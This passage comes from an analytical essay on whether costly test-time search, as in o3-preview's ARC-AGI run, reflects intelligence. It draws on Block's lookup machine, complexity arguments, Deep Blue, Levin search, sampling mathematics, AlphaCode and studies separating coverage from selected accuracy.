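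A definition that leaves out price still requires a choice of budget. Aguilera Briones observes that a phrase like "better than the average human at cognitive tasks" depends on unstated decisions about which humans, which tasks and what conditions of access and effort. Test-time compute is one of these unstated conditions. ARC Prize tested o3-preview at two budgets and got two scores, so a definition based on what the system "can do" has to specify which budget applies.

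Measuring intelligence by what a system can do requires some limit on the resources it can use. With unlimited resources, a program that guessed answer grids at random until a perfect checker accepted one would be exactly as capable as the best solver, so capability would not distinguish between them.

### Block's machine

The philosopher Ned Block argued in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) that no amount of intelligent behaviour is enough for intelligence. He was criticising definitions inspired by Alan Turing's 1950 test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Block first improved the definition to avoid objections about gullible judges, defining intelligence as the capacity to give a sensible sequence of replies to any sequence of remarks. He then described a machine that has this capacity.

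The sequences of sentences that people could type in an hour are very numerous but finite, because English has a finite number of words. A large and clever team could go through them all and keep every sequence that reads as a conversation in which one of the two parties always replies sensibly. To make the replies consistent, the team might give them all the personality of one person, such as Block's Aunt Bertha. A machine then stores these conversations. Each time the judge types a remark, the machine finds the stored conversations that match everything typed so far, picks one at random and prints its next sentence.

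This machine would reply sensibly to anything for an hour. Block thinks it has "the intelligence of a toaster" and that all the intelligence it displays belongs to its programmers. If it makes a clever pun, a programmer thought of that pun beforehand. Block compares it with a man who plays two grandmasters at once and seems brilliant until somebody finds out that he is copying each one's moves against the other.

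Block concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing that produces it. He did not require this processing to resemble ours. He thought it would be crude chauvinism to call Martians who shared our science and films unintelligent just because their minds worked quite differently. He ruled out only processing that is too impoverished, like the machine's, and admitted he could not say exactly what the missing richness consists of.

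Two features of the argument limit its use against o3-preview. Block used "intelligence" to mean having thought or reason at all, not having more of it than someone else, so his example gives no scale for ranking an expensive solver below a cheap one. His machine is also nearly the opposite of a system that searches, because it stores every answer and works out nothing, whereas o3-preview wrote its 1,024 attempts from scratch. An efficient lookup can use very little computation per reply. A model that had memorised thousands of similar puzzles and answered from memory for a few cents would be closer to Block's machine than the expensive run was.

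The argument does support the critics' more general point that the right answer alone may not show how it was produced. Defenders of behavioural definitions have replied in several ways. Legg and Hutter accept the example, but if an agent can solve a huge range of problems, they do not care whether it uses a clever algorithm or "an unfeasibly gigantic look-up table". *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a later journal article, argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its internal processes, reveals its lack of intelligence. The reply that matters most for expensive search starts from the size of the table.

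### The reply from computational complexity

A lookup table trades memory for computation. *Is Complexity Important for Philosophy of Mind?* (2021) gives the example of a person who knows a value by heart and so doesn't have to work it out. This is sensible for a few values, but a table covering conversations would be absurdly large. Block cited an estimate of about 10^30 grammatical English sentences of 20 words. If only 10^15 of them make sense and an hour's conversation takes 100 sentences, there are 10^1500 possible conversations, far more than the number of particles in the universe. Each additional sentence multiplies the number of possible conversations, so the number grows exponentially, and doubling the length of the conversation squares it.

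*Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (Scott Aaronson, 2011) first uses the lookup table to argue against people who think that machines could never pass Turing's test. Since the table is finite, a machine that passes is possible in principle, so anyone who claims it is impossible has to argue that it would need too many resources. Complexity theory, Aaronson's field, studies how the time and memory needed to solve a problem grow with the problem's size. It separates polynomial growth, such as the square or cube of the size, from exponential growth.

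He also reports how other critics used the table's size against the philosopher John Searle, who had argued that a program could pass the test without understanding anything. These critics agreed that a giant table would understand nothing, but pointed out that it could not fit in the universe. If a compact and efficient program passed the test, the natural explanation would be that it represents abstract concepts and can learn and reason, which Searle thought programs lacked.

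Limits on resources restore the link between behaviour and intelligence. A lookup table could reproduce any behaviour, but a table that fits in a buildable machine could cover only a very small part of it. A physically possible machine that converses well on any subject must therefore compress what it knows, and that kind of compression is a good sign of understanding. One researcher, whom Legg and Hutter cite, proposed adding to Turing's test an explicit requirement that the machine have a compressed representation of its subject.

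Aaronson found the reply very interesting but did not endorse it. It would imply that two programs could have exactly the same conversation, yet one thinks and the other doesn't because of how many resources they use, and he was reluctant to take a position on so weighty a matter. Nobody has proved that every program that passes the test needs exponential resources, and Aaronson thinks there is little hope of such a proof while much cleaner conjectures about computation remain unproved. An efficient program that passed would disprove the claim. For now, the reply is best understood as an inference from a machine's efficiency to the most plausible explanation of it.

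Aaronson's distinction between exponential and polynomial growth is more useful for the o3-preview dispute than the table. In his example, a tornado could assemble a Boeing 747 out of a junkyard, but the expected number of tornadoes needed grows exponentially with the number of parts. In simulations, by contrast, evolution often finds good solutions in a number of steps that grows only polynomially, because each generation builds on the last. Both processes involve many attempts, and the total number of attempts doesn't distinguish them.

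Aaronson makes a related point with the pigeonhole principle, which states that 1,001 pigeons cannot fit into 1,000 holes with at most one pigeon per hole. A person sees this immediately. Standard programs for solving logical formulas, when given the problem as a long formula, try one arrangement after another for an exponential number of steps, because they don't detect why every arrangement must fail. This shows search without insight much more clearly than a high price does. Aaronson attaches no philosophical weight to small gaps, such as that between *n* steps and 2*n*, because they depend too much on the technology of the day. The 170-fold difference between the two o3-preview runs is larger, but it is also a fixed multiple, so it doesn't show how the computation grows with difficulty, which is the question that Russell and Subramanian's looser definition raised.

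### What the reply concedes

The reply creates a problem for the capability-based side, which Block pointed out before Aaronson wrote. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of AI research, had argued that the role of intelligence is to keep search from exploding exponentially. The philosopher Daniel Dennett therefore suggested to Block that the behavioural definition should describe intelligence as the capacity to respond sensibly in a way that averts this explosion. Block answered that anyone who accepts the amendment concedes his point, because it makes intelligence depend partly on internal processing.

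He also thought the amendment was unclear. It might require a system to avoid exponential growth altogether. In that case people may not be intelligent, since our minds may cope only because the problems we meet are short enough. Or it might require a system only to delay that growth for long enough. Then a version of his machine might qualify if it had a smaller vocabulary, a tree of replies without duplication, and a few conversational tricks to hide what it lacked.

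Both meanings are relevant to expensive search. A system that writes a thousand attempts at a puzzle may well be spending money to postpone a combinatorial explosion, and it will fail when the next puzzle needs a million attempts. Its defenders can answer that every solver, human or artificial, eventually reaches a problem that is too large. The question is then how much larger a problem the system can solve with a given increase in budget, and one can measure that without deciding whether the system has a mind.

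Block also described a computer that predicts exactly what you would type by calculating the movement of every particle in your body. It needs no exponential search, yet he thought it arguably had no thoughts of its own. Few people have firm intuitions about this machine, and he admitted that his argument was incomplete. If he is right, efficiency in the complexity theorist's sense isn't sufficient for intelligence either.

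Defenders of capability-based definitions therefore have to accept that resources affect what we can infer from behaviour, but this concession is smaller than it might seem. Physics sets the limit that excludes the giant table, and every system that has ever produced an answer has stayed within that limit, including o3-preview at $4,560 per task. The argument gives no reason to think that a solver is less intelligent if it costs $4,560 per task rather than $5.

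The concession matters more on narrow tests. The table of all conversations is impossible, but a table of the answers to 100 leaked puzzles would fit on a sheet of paper. A system could answer a small test perfectly by lookup, so its answers prove little unless the questions are new to it. Broad tests with new questions therefore rule out much of the lookup that people often expect a limit on spending to rule out.

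### Deep Blue

Chess is a real case of machines succeeding through massive search. In May 1997 Deep Blue, a computer IBM built to play chess, beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ to 2½ in a six-game match. It examined roughly 100 million to 200 million positions per second, depending on the position. At three minutes per move, a normal tournament pace, that is 18 to 36 billion positions per move. Human players examine at most a tiny fraction of that number.

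Deep Blue is a clear example of how more computation can postpone an exponential explosion. A typical chess position has about 35 legal moves, each of which has about 35 replies. Programs can skip many lines that a sensible opponent would never allow, but even in the best case the work multiplies by about six for each further move by either side. A machine 170 times slower than Deep Blue would therefore have looked ahead only about three fewer moves, counting each side's moves separately. The enormous amount of extra computation let Deep Blue look only modestly further ahead, but this helped it beat the best player in the world.

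In the *New York Review of Books* in 2010, Kasparov compared Deep Blue's intelligence to that of a programmable alarm clock, and added that losing to a $10 million alarm clock had not made him feel any better. Drew McDermott, a computer scientist at Yale, had defended the machine in the *New York Times* shortly after the match. He wrote that denying that Deep Blue really thinks about chess is like denying that an aeroplane really flies because it doesn't flap its wings. In his view, the critics assumed that intelligent behaviour can only come from intelligent steps. He argued that no single step in a brain is intelligent either, so the whole search could be intelligent even though examining one more position is not.

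McDermott's comparison is a good reply to the objection that Deep Blue's method was unlike a human's, and Block makes the same point with his Martians. The comparison is a weaker reply to the objection that other people supplied the thinking. Deep Blue's engineers and the grandmasters who advised them had given it thousands of features for judging positions, a book of opening moves, and databases of the correct results for endgames with very few pieces. The databases are small working versions of Block's table, and they were feasible only because so few pieces remained. Deep Blue therefore combined search with stored answers and human judgement.

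McDermott agreed that Deep Blue had very little intelligence, but his reason was that it could do nothing except play chess. Legg and Hutter reach the same conclusion from their formula. Deep Blue earns a high reward in one fairly complicated environment and almost none in the others, like the specialist in the table above. They rank it below a very simple program that records which action has earned the best reward after each observation and usually repeats it, because the simple program earns some reward almost everywhere. They also note that if the rules of chess changed, Kasparov would still be a formidable player, while Deep Blue would be useless until its engineers reworked it.

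Neither verdict depends on the billions of positions searched. Under a capability-based definition, an expensive success can be weak evidence of intelligence if the system can do little else. ARC tasks all differ from one another, so o3-preview's score of 87.5% shows more breadth than a chess title does, but they are still grid puzzles in one format, and OpenAI had trained the model on such puzzles. Its performance on unrelated problems would be better evidence of general ability than its sample count or its score per dollar.

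### Why outcomes can matter at any price

Some results are equally real however much search it took to find them. A mathematical proof is correct if every step follows, and once someone has found it, everyone can use it for free. A drug that works will help patients no matter how many failed molecules a program proposed first. A cyberattack does the same damage whether the attacker's software found the weakness on its first attempt or its thousandth.

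The test in each case is whether the result is worth more to somebody than the search costs. Price still affects who can afford the search and how often. A break-in that costs $10,000 may be attractive to a criminal group with one rich target but pointless for a fraudster who wants to attack a million households. Price matters most for work that people need done repeatedly, such as answering customers' questions, because the cost recurs with each case, whereas one success can be enough for a discovery.

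Tests of AI systems' ability to carry out cyberattacks show why budgets matter when measuring what a system can do. In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported trials in which AI agents attempted simulated attacks on computer networks. The agents generally got further with more tokens, and the gains had not levelled off at the largest budget tested. A test with a small budget would therefore have underestimated what a well-funded attacker could do with the same models, so it would be a mistake for network defenders to discount the larger result because it was expensive.

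This argument shows that expensive capabilities are important, but not quite that they are intelligence. Legg and Hutter half acknowledge the difference when they defend their measure by writing that an agent with a high score would be a powerful and flexible piece of technology whether or not one considers the score a measure of intelligence. Chen, following Carnap, holds that a definition of a word like "intelligence" is never strictly right or wrong, only more or less satisfactory for a purpose. A capability-based definition is more satisfactory for judging what harm or benefit a system could cause, provided that the evaluator reports the budget. It is less satisfactory for predicting how the system will handle an unfamiliar problem with no checker, because a larger budget then produces more candidate answers without showing which one is right.

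## How much of an answer comes from search and how much from the model

The success of an expensive search depends on how well the solver chooses where to look and how many places it can check. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon gave the classic account of how the two relate in their 1975 Turing Award lecture, published in 1976. They held that stating a problem means specifying a test that recognises solutions and a generator that produces possible ones. Solving it means running the generator until something passes the test. Every solver therefore searches, but some have much better generators than others.

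Newell and Simon's example is the equation AX + B = CX + D. One generator could propose numbers for X until one fits, and nobody would call it intelligent. A better one uses the fact that subtracting the same quantity from both sides leaves the solution unchanged. It compares the equation with the form it needs, X = some number, finds the unwanted CX on the right and subtracts it from both sides. It reaches the answer in a few steps without a wrong turn, because its knowledge of algebra keeps it from producing most of the wrong candidates.

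If a problem takes six steps and each step offers ten options, there are a million sequences to try. A generator that narrows each step to two plausible options leaves only 64. This is what Newell and Simon meant by averting the exponential explosion of search.

On this account, how much a solver searches does not measure its intelligence. A difficult problem is one that would take a solver a great deal of search without the right knowledge. A solver with that knowledge goes straight to the answer. It searches widely only where its knowledge runs out, which happens to even very good solvers.

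Newell and Simon also pointed out that intelligence can't help when solutions are scattered at random, because no solver can then do better than luck. A padlock's combination is like this, so comparing o3-preview with someone who tries every combination is slightly unfair. An ARC puzzle has a pattern, and a solver that detects it needs fewer attempts.

In "Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry", Newell and Simon were too pessimistic about brute force in chess. They noted that grandmasters seldom explore more than a hundred branches while programs explored up to a million, and they doubted that faster search would lead to good play. Deep Blue later won through fast search, with a lot of help from human chess knowledge. But they were right that selective search usually only postpones the exponential growth in branches, and faster hardware can postpone it too. It would be useful to know how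 much a given success depended on selectivity and how much on hardware.

### One bit of guidance is worth a doubling of search

The mathematician Leonid Levin's work of the early 1970s provides a common unit for guidance and computation. Levin's measure, written Kt, adds to a program's length the running time that Chollet's formula leaves out:

Kt(x) = the smallest value of (length of p + log₂ t), over all programs p that output x in t steps

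A program's value is its length in bits plus the base-2 logarithm of its running time, so each doubling of the running time adds one bit. A 20-bit program that takes 1,024 steps has a value of 30. A 25-bit program that does the same job in eight steps has a value of 28, and the lower value makes it the better description.

The logarithm comes from a search method that Levin also devised. The method runs all possible programs side by side and gives each a share of the computer's time, which halves with every extra bit of length. A program of 30 bits gets about a billionth of the time. If it needs 1,000 steps, the whole search takes about a trillion steps to reach its answer, which a fast checker then has to confirm. If someone who understands the problem can supply ten of the 30 bits in advance, the search takes only about a billion steps. Each bit of good guidance halves the computation,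 so a solver without that bit can make up for it by searching twice as much.

Levin's unit gives a conversion rate between knowledge and computation, which Chollet's formula lacks. That rate describes a blind search through programs, though, and isn't a fact about intelligence. The unit also makes large differences in spending look small, because each doubling of computation adds one bit. The 170-fold difference in tokens between the two o3-preview runs is 7.4 bits. Levin's unit works for asking where an answer came from, but the dollar cost is more useful to someone deciding whether to pay for the larger run.

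### How many bits 1,024 attempts can supply

If the answer to an ARC puzzle is a 10-by-10 grid with ten possible colours per cell, there are 10^100 ways to fill it. Picking out the right one takes about 332 bits, or the answers to about 332 yes-or-no questions. Making *k* attempts can multiply the chance of success by at most *k*, which is worth at most log₂ *k* bits. So 1,024 attempts supply at most ten bits, and the other 322 must come from elsewhere. Even a trillion attempts would supply only about 40 bits.

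The demonstrations and the test input contain much of the information, so the model should not get credit for all 322 bits. In many puzzles most of the output is a copy of the input, and a solver can notice this by comparing the two grids in each demonstration. A solver that knows only that five cells change colour has about 4.4 trillion possible answers left, or 42 bits.

Filling the grid uniformly at random is also a very weak baseline. A fairer comparison is the kind of program search that won the 2020 competition. With 100 grid operations there are 100 million four-step programs, so identifying the right one takes about 27 bits of information.

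| What the solver starts with | Possibilities left | Bits needed | Most that 1,024 attempts could supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the size of the grid and the ten colours | 10^100 | 332 | 3% |
| The knowledge that five cells of the input change colour | 4.4 trillion | 42 | 24% |
| A library of 100 operations, four of which solve the puzzle | 100 million | 27 | 38% |

The share of the answer that comes from search therefore depends on the baseline. A defender of o3-preview can correctly calculate that the number of attempts supplied 3% of the answer, and a critic can correctly calculate 38%. The critic's baseline includes a library that people wrote with such puzzles in mind, and their knowledge accounts for the bits missing from the last row. Even with that library, 1,024 blind guesses would include the right four-step program for only about one puzzle in 100,000.

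Counting samples also understates the amount of search, because each sample was about 56,000 tokens long and the model may have tried and rejected several rules within it. If o3-preview had used every hundred tokens, roughly enough to write out a 10-by-10 grid, for a completely new candidate, its 57 million tokens per puzzle would have contained 570,000 candidates, or about 19 bits of search. That is most of the 27 bits in the last row but a small part of the 332 in the first. The assumption strongly favors the critic, since a model also needs tokens to describe the grids and work through each idea.

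### What repeated sampling can do

If each attempt has a chance *p* of being right, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts is right is:

1 − (1 − p)^k

The term (1 − p)^k is the chance that all the attempts fail. The table gives the result for several values of *p*, rounded.

| Chance that one attempt is right | 6 attempts | 1,024 attempts | 1 million attempts |
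|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| 10% | 47% | 100% | 100% |
| 1% | 6% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.1% | 0.6% | 64% | 100% |
| 1 in a million | below 0.001% | 0.1% | 63% |
| 1 in a billion | below 0.001% | below 0.001% | 0.1% |

Sampling can amplify an ability that a model has only weakly, but it can't supply one that is practically absent. Extra attempts make the most difference when the number of attempts, *k*, is close to 1/*p*, where *p* is the chance that a single attempt succeeds. With far fewer attempts, success is unlikely. With far more, the solver would probably have succeeded anyway, so the additional spending is wasted. A model with a 1% chance per attempt is almost certain to succeed within 1,024 attempts, while a model with a one-in-a-billion chance gains almost nothing from them.

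The formula assumes that a checker can recognise a correct attempt. It also applies to one puzzle at a time, so a model's average score is not enough to predict how much it would gain from more attempts. Suppose two models each score 5% with one attempt per puzzle. The first has a 5% chance of solving any puzzle, while the second always solves the same 5% of puzzles and never solves the rest. With 1,024 attempts per puzzle and a perfect checker, the first would solve practically every puzzle and the second would still score 5%.

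### Whether a weaker model could have bought the same score

Chollet's remark that nobody could have got o3-preview's results by giving GPT-4 more compute is a claim about *p*, the chance that a single attempt succeeds. He was contrasting o3-preview with earlier models, whose ARC scores had risen only from 0% for GPT-3 to 5% for GPT-4o. *OpenAI's o3* (2024), an article in Nathan Lambert's AI newsletter Interconnects, puts GPT-4 at 2%. If GPT-3's chance on a typical puzzle was one in a trillion, even a million attempts would almost certainly have failed. In that case, a larger compute budget can't explain the difference between GPT-3 and o3-preview.

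The argument is plausible, but GPT-3's score of zero doesn't prove it. A model with a 0.5% chance of solving each of 400 puzzles would score zero about one time in seven if it tried each puzzle once. With 1,024 attempts per puzzle and a perfect checker, the same model would solve 99% of them. Finding out whether GPT-3 was such a model would have required sampling it thousands of times per puzzle.

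Ryan Greenblatt's program search did roughly this with GPT-4o. In his account for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, he reports generating about 8,000 programs per puzzle, 3,000 of them repairs, then taking a majority vote among those that reproduced the demonstrations. The rise from 5% to 43% shows that GPT-4o could solve many puzzles it failed at the first attempt, though thousands of attempts still left more than half unsolved. The gain isn't due to sampling alone, because Greenblatt also designed the prompts, gave the model a text description of how its output differed from the correct one, and had it write programs that a computer could check exactly.

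In September 2024, ARC Prize compared this result with OpenAI's o1, the predecessor of o3. It argued that accuracy rises with the logarithm of compute as long as an outside checker can recognise the right answer, so each doubling of compute adds about the same number of points. The sampling formula produces this pattern if the model's chance of solving a puzzle in one attempt varies enormously between puzzles, with about as many puzzles at one in a thousand as at one in ten thousand or one in a hundred thousand. Each tenfold increase in attempts then makes the next group likely to be solved. The trend ends when no groups are left, and no formula can predict how many attempts that will take.

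Chollet and colleagues' estimate that Greenblatt's method would need about 100 million programs per puzzle to reach 85% relies on such a trend. It extrapolates over more than 15 doublings from the 2,048 programs per puzzle that ARC Prize gives for the 43% result, so it could be badly wrong. If it is about right, then o3-preview's advantage depends greatly on the unit:

- Per attempt, o3-preview needed about 1,000 samples to pass 85%, where GPT-4o would need 100 million programs. This is a factor of about 100,000, or 17 bits of guidance.
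- Per dollar, the estimated cost of Greenblatt's method is perhaps ten times that of the larger o3-preview run, or about three bits.

The two figures differ so much because each o3-preview attempt cost much more, about $4.45. Much of its better guidance per attempt came from thinking for longer, which is also computation. So Chollet's claim is very likely true of asking GPT-4 the same question repeatedly, but less clearly true of GPT-4o with a well-designed search and an exact checker.

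Later results confirm that a good search procedure can lift a model well above its ordinary score. The AI company Imbue (2026) reported that running the open-weight model Kimi K2.5 inside an evolutionary search raised its score on the public ARC-AGI-2 tasks from 12.1% to 34.0%, at $2.67 per task. In such a search, the model writes candidate solutions, the procedure keeps the better ones, and the model then writes variations on those. Unlike independent sampling, each round uses information from the last. Imbue was testing its own method, and it warns that scores on the public tasks aren't fully comparable with those on ARC Prize's leaderboard.

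### Whether the o3-preview run was a search

In ARC Prize's post, Chollet conjectured that o3-preview searched through chains of thought, perhaps in a way that resembled Monte Carlo tree search, which DeepMind's AlphaZero used to play board games. This kind of search builds a tree of possible continuations, estimates how promising each branch is, and mostly explores the best ones. Chollet attributed the cost of thousands of dollars per puzzle to the enormous number of paths the search explores, including backtracking.

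He also saw a weakness in such a system. Greenblatt could run his Python programs on the demonstrations and see errors immediately. A chain of thought in ordinary language can't be run, so another model has to judge it, and that judgement may fail on unfamiliar puzzles.

Interconnects argued that the run involved no tree search. At o1's price of $60 per million tokens, a cost of about $5,000 per puzzle implied some 80 million tokens. No model could write that many in a single answer, so people had started to imagine elaborate kinds of search. But divided among 1,024 separate answers, the total came to about 78,000 tokens each, a plausible length for one chain of reasoning. ARC Prize's token counts later lowered that figure to about 55,000. The article concluded that the simplest explanation was that one model wrote 1,024 independent answers and a procedure submitted the most common one. OpenAI's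 charts for o1 had already shown results from a majority vote among 64 samples.

The token counts support this view. With the larger budget, samples stayed the same length on the semi-private puzzles and were shorter on the public ones. They should have grown longer if the model had explored more deeply within each attempt, so the extra money went to more attempts. Each sample could still contain a tree search of fixed size, but that search would not explain the 170-fold increase in tokens.

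OpenAI's later statements also suggest a simple design. The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 model shows major gains through reinforcement learning scaling* quotes Nat McAleese, an OpenAI researcher, who described the o models as still "just" large language models, trained with reinforcement learning. In this training, a model attempts many problems, and whatever led to success is strengthened. Lambert also wrote in a comment on Interconnects that many people at OpenAI had signalled approval when he abandoned his earlier theory of a more complicated method. That is weak evidence, because it is second-hand and people can signal approval without committing to a specific claim.

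OpenAI's most detailed account is *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025), which describes testing a version of o3 on the six problems of the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a contest for school students. OpenAI drew 1,024 samples per problem and selected the 50 that had used the most test-time compute. An earlier model, o1-ioi, had needed 10,000 samples per subtask and a hand-designed selection procedure. The o3 model did some of the checking itself within a sample, for example by writing a slow brute-force program and comparing its output with that of a faster candidate program.

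That procedure can't have been the whole method on ARC, where a solver may submit only two answers per test input. OpenAI does not appear to have published how it got from 1,024 samples to those two. If it used a vote, the right answer had to be among the model's most common answers, which is much harder than appearing once. For example, if the model gives the right answer 10% of the time and no wrong answer more than 5% of the time, six samples will miss the right answer in more than half of cases. With 1,024 samples, the right answer appears about 102 times and the most common wrong answer at most about 51 times, so the vote almost certainly succeeds. But if the model is right only once in 1,000 attempts, about one of the 1,024 samples will be correct, and it will get fewer votes than any mistake the model makes twice.

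If the run used a vote, the extra attempts showed which answer the model gives most often. They could reveal a slight tendency toward the right answer, but they could not make use of a correct answer that came up only by luck. This is still search in the broad sense, but it isn't brute force, because success would depend on the model giving the right answer more often than every rival, or every rival but one.

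The smaller run supports the same conclusion without any assumption about the method. Choosing among six samples can supply at most 2.6 bits of information, yet the 1,024-sample run solved only about 12 more of the 100 semi-private puzzles. If it also solved everything the smaller run had, then roughly six in every seven of its successes didn't need 1,024 samples. The objection that the answers came from making many attempts applies mainly to those 12 puzzles, and even on those the model must have done much better than blind guessing.

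### Search without expense

A search can be cheap, and one recent system's searches cost far less than a language model's answers. But ARC Prize often treats searching and spending as the same fault, and its notes on ARC-AGI-2 contrast finding a solution "efficiently" with finding it "exhaustively".

*Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger, 2026) presents AlexNot, a system with no neural network. For each puzzle, it looks for a short program that reproduces the demonstrations, on the principle that the program that best compresses the data has probably captured the rule. It finds candidates by evolutionary search, and hand-written pattern-matchers that encode basic ideas such as movement and counting direct the search towards likely changes.

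Case and Danger report that their search program, AlexNot, scored 13.33% on the public ARC-AGI-2 tasks, or 16 of 120 puzzles, using 30 seconds of processor time per puzzle at a cost of $0.000035. *ARC Prize 2025* reports that the three best entries in that year's contest scored 24.0%, 16.5% and 12.6% at about $0.20 per puzzle, more than 5,000 times as much. The scores don't establish a ranking, because the contest entries ran on private puzzles and AlexNot ran on public ones that its designers could inspect. AlexNot's score is also self-reported. When Case and Danger combined AlexNot with the 2025 winner, the combination scored 31.53% on the contest's leaderboard, which suggests that the cheap search solves some puzzles that the neural system misses.

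AlexNot relies on search more openly than o3-preview did, and costs over 100 million times less per puzzle. Critics who object to expense should therefore admire it, unless they also object to search itself. In Newell and Simon's terms, its pattern-matchers provide the selectivity that keeps the search small. People wrote those pattern-matchers, so Chollet's formula would count them as priors and give the system a lower score. AlexNot also fails on 104 of the 120 puzzles, so its low price doesn't make it the better solver.

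*Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026), from Cognizant, shows how a model's guidance can replace search. The researchers set out to train a model that would score candidate grids to steer an evolutionary search. The search worked less well than they had hoped, but the small model they had built to propose candidates did so very well. With 75 million parameters, it solved about 76% of the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, with a ranking step choosing among its candidates. Training it and generating all the answers took a little over four hours on a single graphics processor. Because it was trained only on ARC data, its guidance came from extensive practice on one kind of puzzle and would be of little use elsewhere.

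## Massive sampling in practice, and picking the right answer

A system that writes thousands of candidate answers can usually submit only a few, so massive sampling helps only when a checker can find a correct one. The main experiments used very different checkers, and the same number of samples improved results far more with some than with others.

### From hand-written operations to generated programs

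The brute-force program that won the 2020 ARC competition tested its candidate solutions against the demonstration pairs. Ferré (2021), in *First Steps of an Approach to the ARC Challenge*, notes that its grid operations were hand-crafted. Running a short chain of these operations on three small grids takes very little compute, so the program could try many chains even if nearly all of them were wrong.

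Entrants could also use the contest's own scores as a checker, by submitting several versions of a program and keeping the one that scored best, partly by luck. Weights & Biases' *Thoughts on the ARC benchmark* criticises the organisers for having no private leaderboard, which meant the 100 hidden tasks used for the ranking also produced the scores entrants saw while they worked. The winner's score fell only from about 20% to 17% on the later semi-private set, so luck probably explains little of the result, although the two sets may differ in difficulty.

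AlphaCode, which DeepMind announced in February 2022, replaced the hand-written operations with a language model. It competed on programming-contest problems, where a contestant reads a task description and submits a program, which the contest site runs on hidden tests. *From Provable Correctness to Probabilistic Generation* (2025), a review of automatic programming methods, reports that DeepMind trained the model on 715 gigabytes of public code and then on a collection of contest problems. For each new problem, AlphaCode wrote millions of programs in Python and C++.

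AlphaCode then had to reduce its generated programs to a handful. It ran them on each problem's small example tests and discarded those that failed, then grouped the rest by behaviour to avoid submitting several versions of the same idea. In simulations of ten recent contests, its average rank was within the top 54.3% of more than 5,000 human contestants, according to *An Empirical Evaluation of Competitive Programming AI* (2022). DeepMind's paper, *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022), calls this roughly the level of the median competitor and describes the massive sampling and the filtering as essential. It also reports no evidence that AlphaCode copied important parts of existing solutions.

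AlphaCode's ranking measures its performance after selection, because the hidden tests were run only on the few programs it submitted. The ranking is much better evidence of what the whole system could do than a count of problems for which one of a million programs happened to be right.

Ryan Greenblatt applied a similar approach to ARC in June 2024, using GPT-4o for program search, and his account for Redwood Research compares it to AlphaCode. His post *Getting 50% (SoTA) on ARC-AGI with GPT-4o* reports 50% accuracy on public ARC tasks, while the search scored 43% on the semi-private set. The gap could come from the smaller number of programs in the semi-private run, from the different tasks, or from public puzzles that GPT-4o had seen in training.

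Greenblatt spent about six days on the prompts, the grid descriptions and other refinements. He reports that this work improved the results substantially over simply sampling 8,000 programs, so some of the credit for the score belongs to him.

Chollet responded that a trained network can make program search tractable by guiding it through the space of possible programs. On this view, the success came from combining the two, and it doesn't show that a language model can adapt to new puzzles by itself. Others who discussed the post gave GPT-4o more credit. A model that reads three examples and then writes a program that fits them has arguably learned something from them, even though its parameters haven't changed.

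The two sides agreed on what the system did but disagreed about where the learning happened. Chollet's account explains why the system needed thousands of programs, while the reply explains why it didn't need the vastly larger number that blind search would have. After reading about the 43% result, Jeremy Berman wondered whether the best models already had the necessary understanding and only needed enough prodding. His evolutionary version of the search, described in *How I came in first on ARC-AGI-Pub using Sonnet 3.5*, reached 53.6%.

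### Coverage and the score after selection

In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) measured the effects of repeated sampling with several models on five sets of problems: two of mathematics word problems, and one each of formal proofs, contest programming, and real bugs from software projects on GitHub. They drew 10,000 independent samples per problem for most tasks, but only 250 per software bug because each attempt involves a long series of steps.

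Coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct sample, rose a great deal:

| Task | Model | Coverage with one sample | Coverage with many samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | Pythia-160M | 0.27% | 57% (10,000 samples) |
| CodeContests (contest programming) | Gemma-2B | 0.02% | 7.1% (10,000 samples) |
| SWE-bench Lite (software bugs) | DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct | 15.9% | 56% (250 samples) |

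Brown and colleagues found that many of these curves follow a simple formula, in which *c* is the coverage after *k* samples, and *a* and *b* are constants fitted to each model and task:

c ≈ exp(a × k^b)

Both constants are negative when coverage rises towards 100%. Fitting the formula to just the two SWE-bench figures in the table gives an *a* of about −1.84 and a *b* of about −0.21, which puts coverage at 39% for 25 samples and 70% for 2,500. Each tenfold increase in samples adds less coverage than the one before. The real curves don't all follow the formula closely.

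Pythia-160M is a tiny model that almost never solves a MATH problem at the first attempt. Answers to these problems are short, often a single number, so 10,000 attempts can easily include the right one by luck. Brown and colleagues checked the reasoning by hand for a better model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on easier school problems, and found that 96 of 105 solutions with the right final answer also had sound reasoning. That doesn't show that Pythia's rare successes were soundly reasoned. The Pythia models solved none of the contest programming problems in 10,000 attempts, perhaps because a working program is much harder to hit on by chance than a number. Brown and colleagues instead suspect that these models had seen less code in training.

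Brown and colleagues compare the 56% on SWE-bench with the 43% that the best system of the time reached with one attempt per bug. But they counted a bug as fixed if any of 250 attempts passed the benchmark's grading tests. A programmer with a new bug doesn't have those tests, and would have to choose one of the 250 attempts some other way.

On the mathematics problems, Brown and colleagues measured how much accuracy is lost when one answer must be selected from many samples. With 10,000 samples per problem, Llama-3-8B-Instruct produced at least one right answer for 126 of 128 MATH problems, a coverage of 98.44%. They then tried three common ways of choosing an answer without an answer key: a majority vote, the answer scored highest by a separately trained judging model (a reward model), and a vote weighted by those scores. The best method chose the right answer for 53 problems, or 41.41%.

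On more than half of the problems, then, the system generated a correct answer but submitted a wrong one. The gap widened with more samples, as coverage rose from 82.9% to 98.44% between 100 and 10,000 samples while the best selected score rose by less than one point. A critic who quotes 41% for this model and a defender who quotes 98% are describing the same 10,000 samples with different checkers.

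A smaller version of the gap appears with only two samples. *FrontierMath Tier 4*, from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, reports two runs of an older model, GPT-5 Pro, on 48 very hard mathematics problems. The model solved six problems (13%) in each run, but not all the same six, so it solved eight (17%) across both. Reaching 17% in practice would require knowing which run's answer to trust on each problem.

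### How strict a checker has to be

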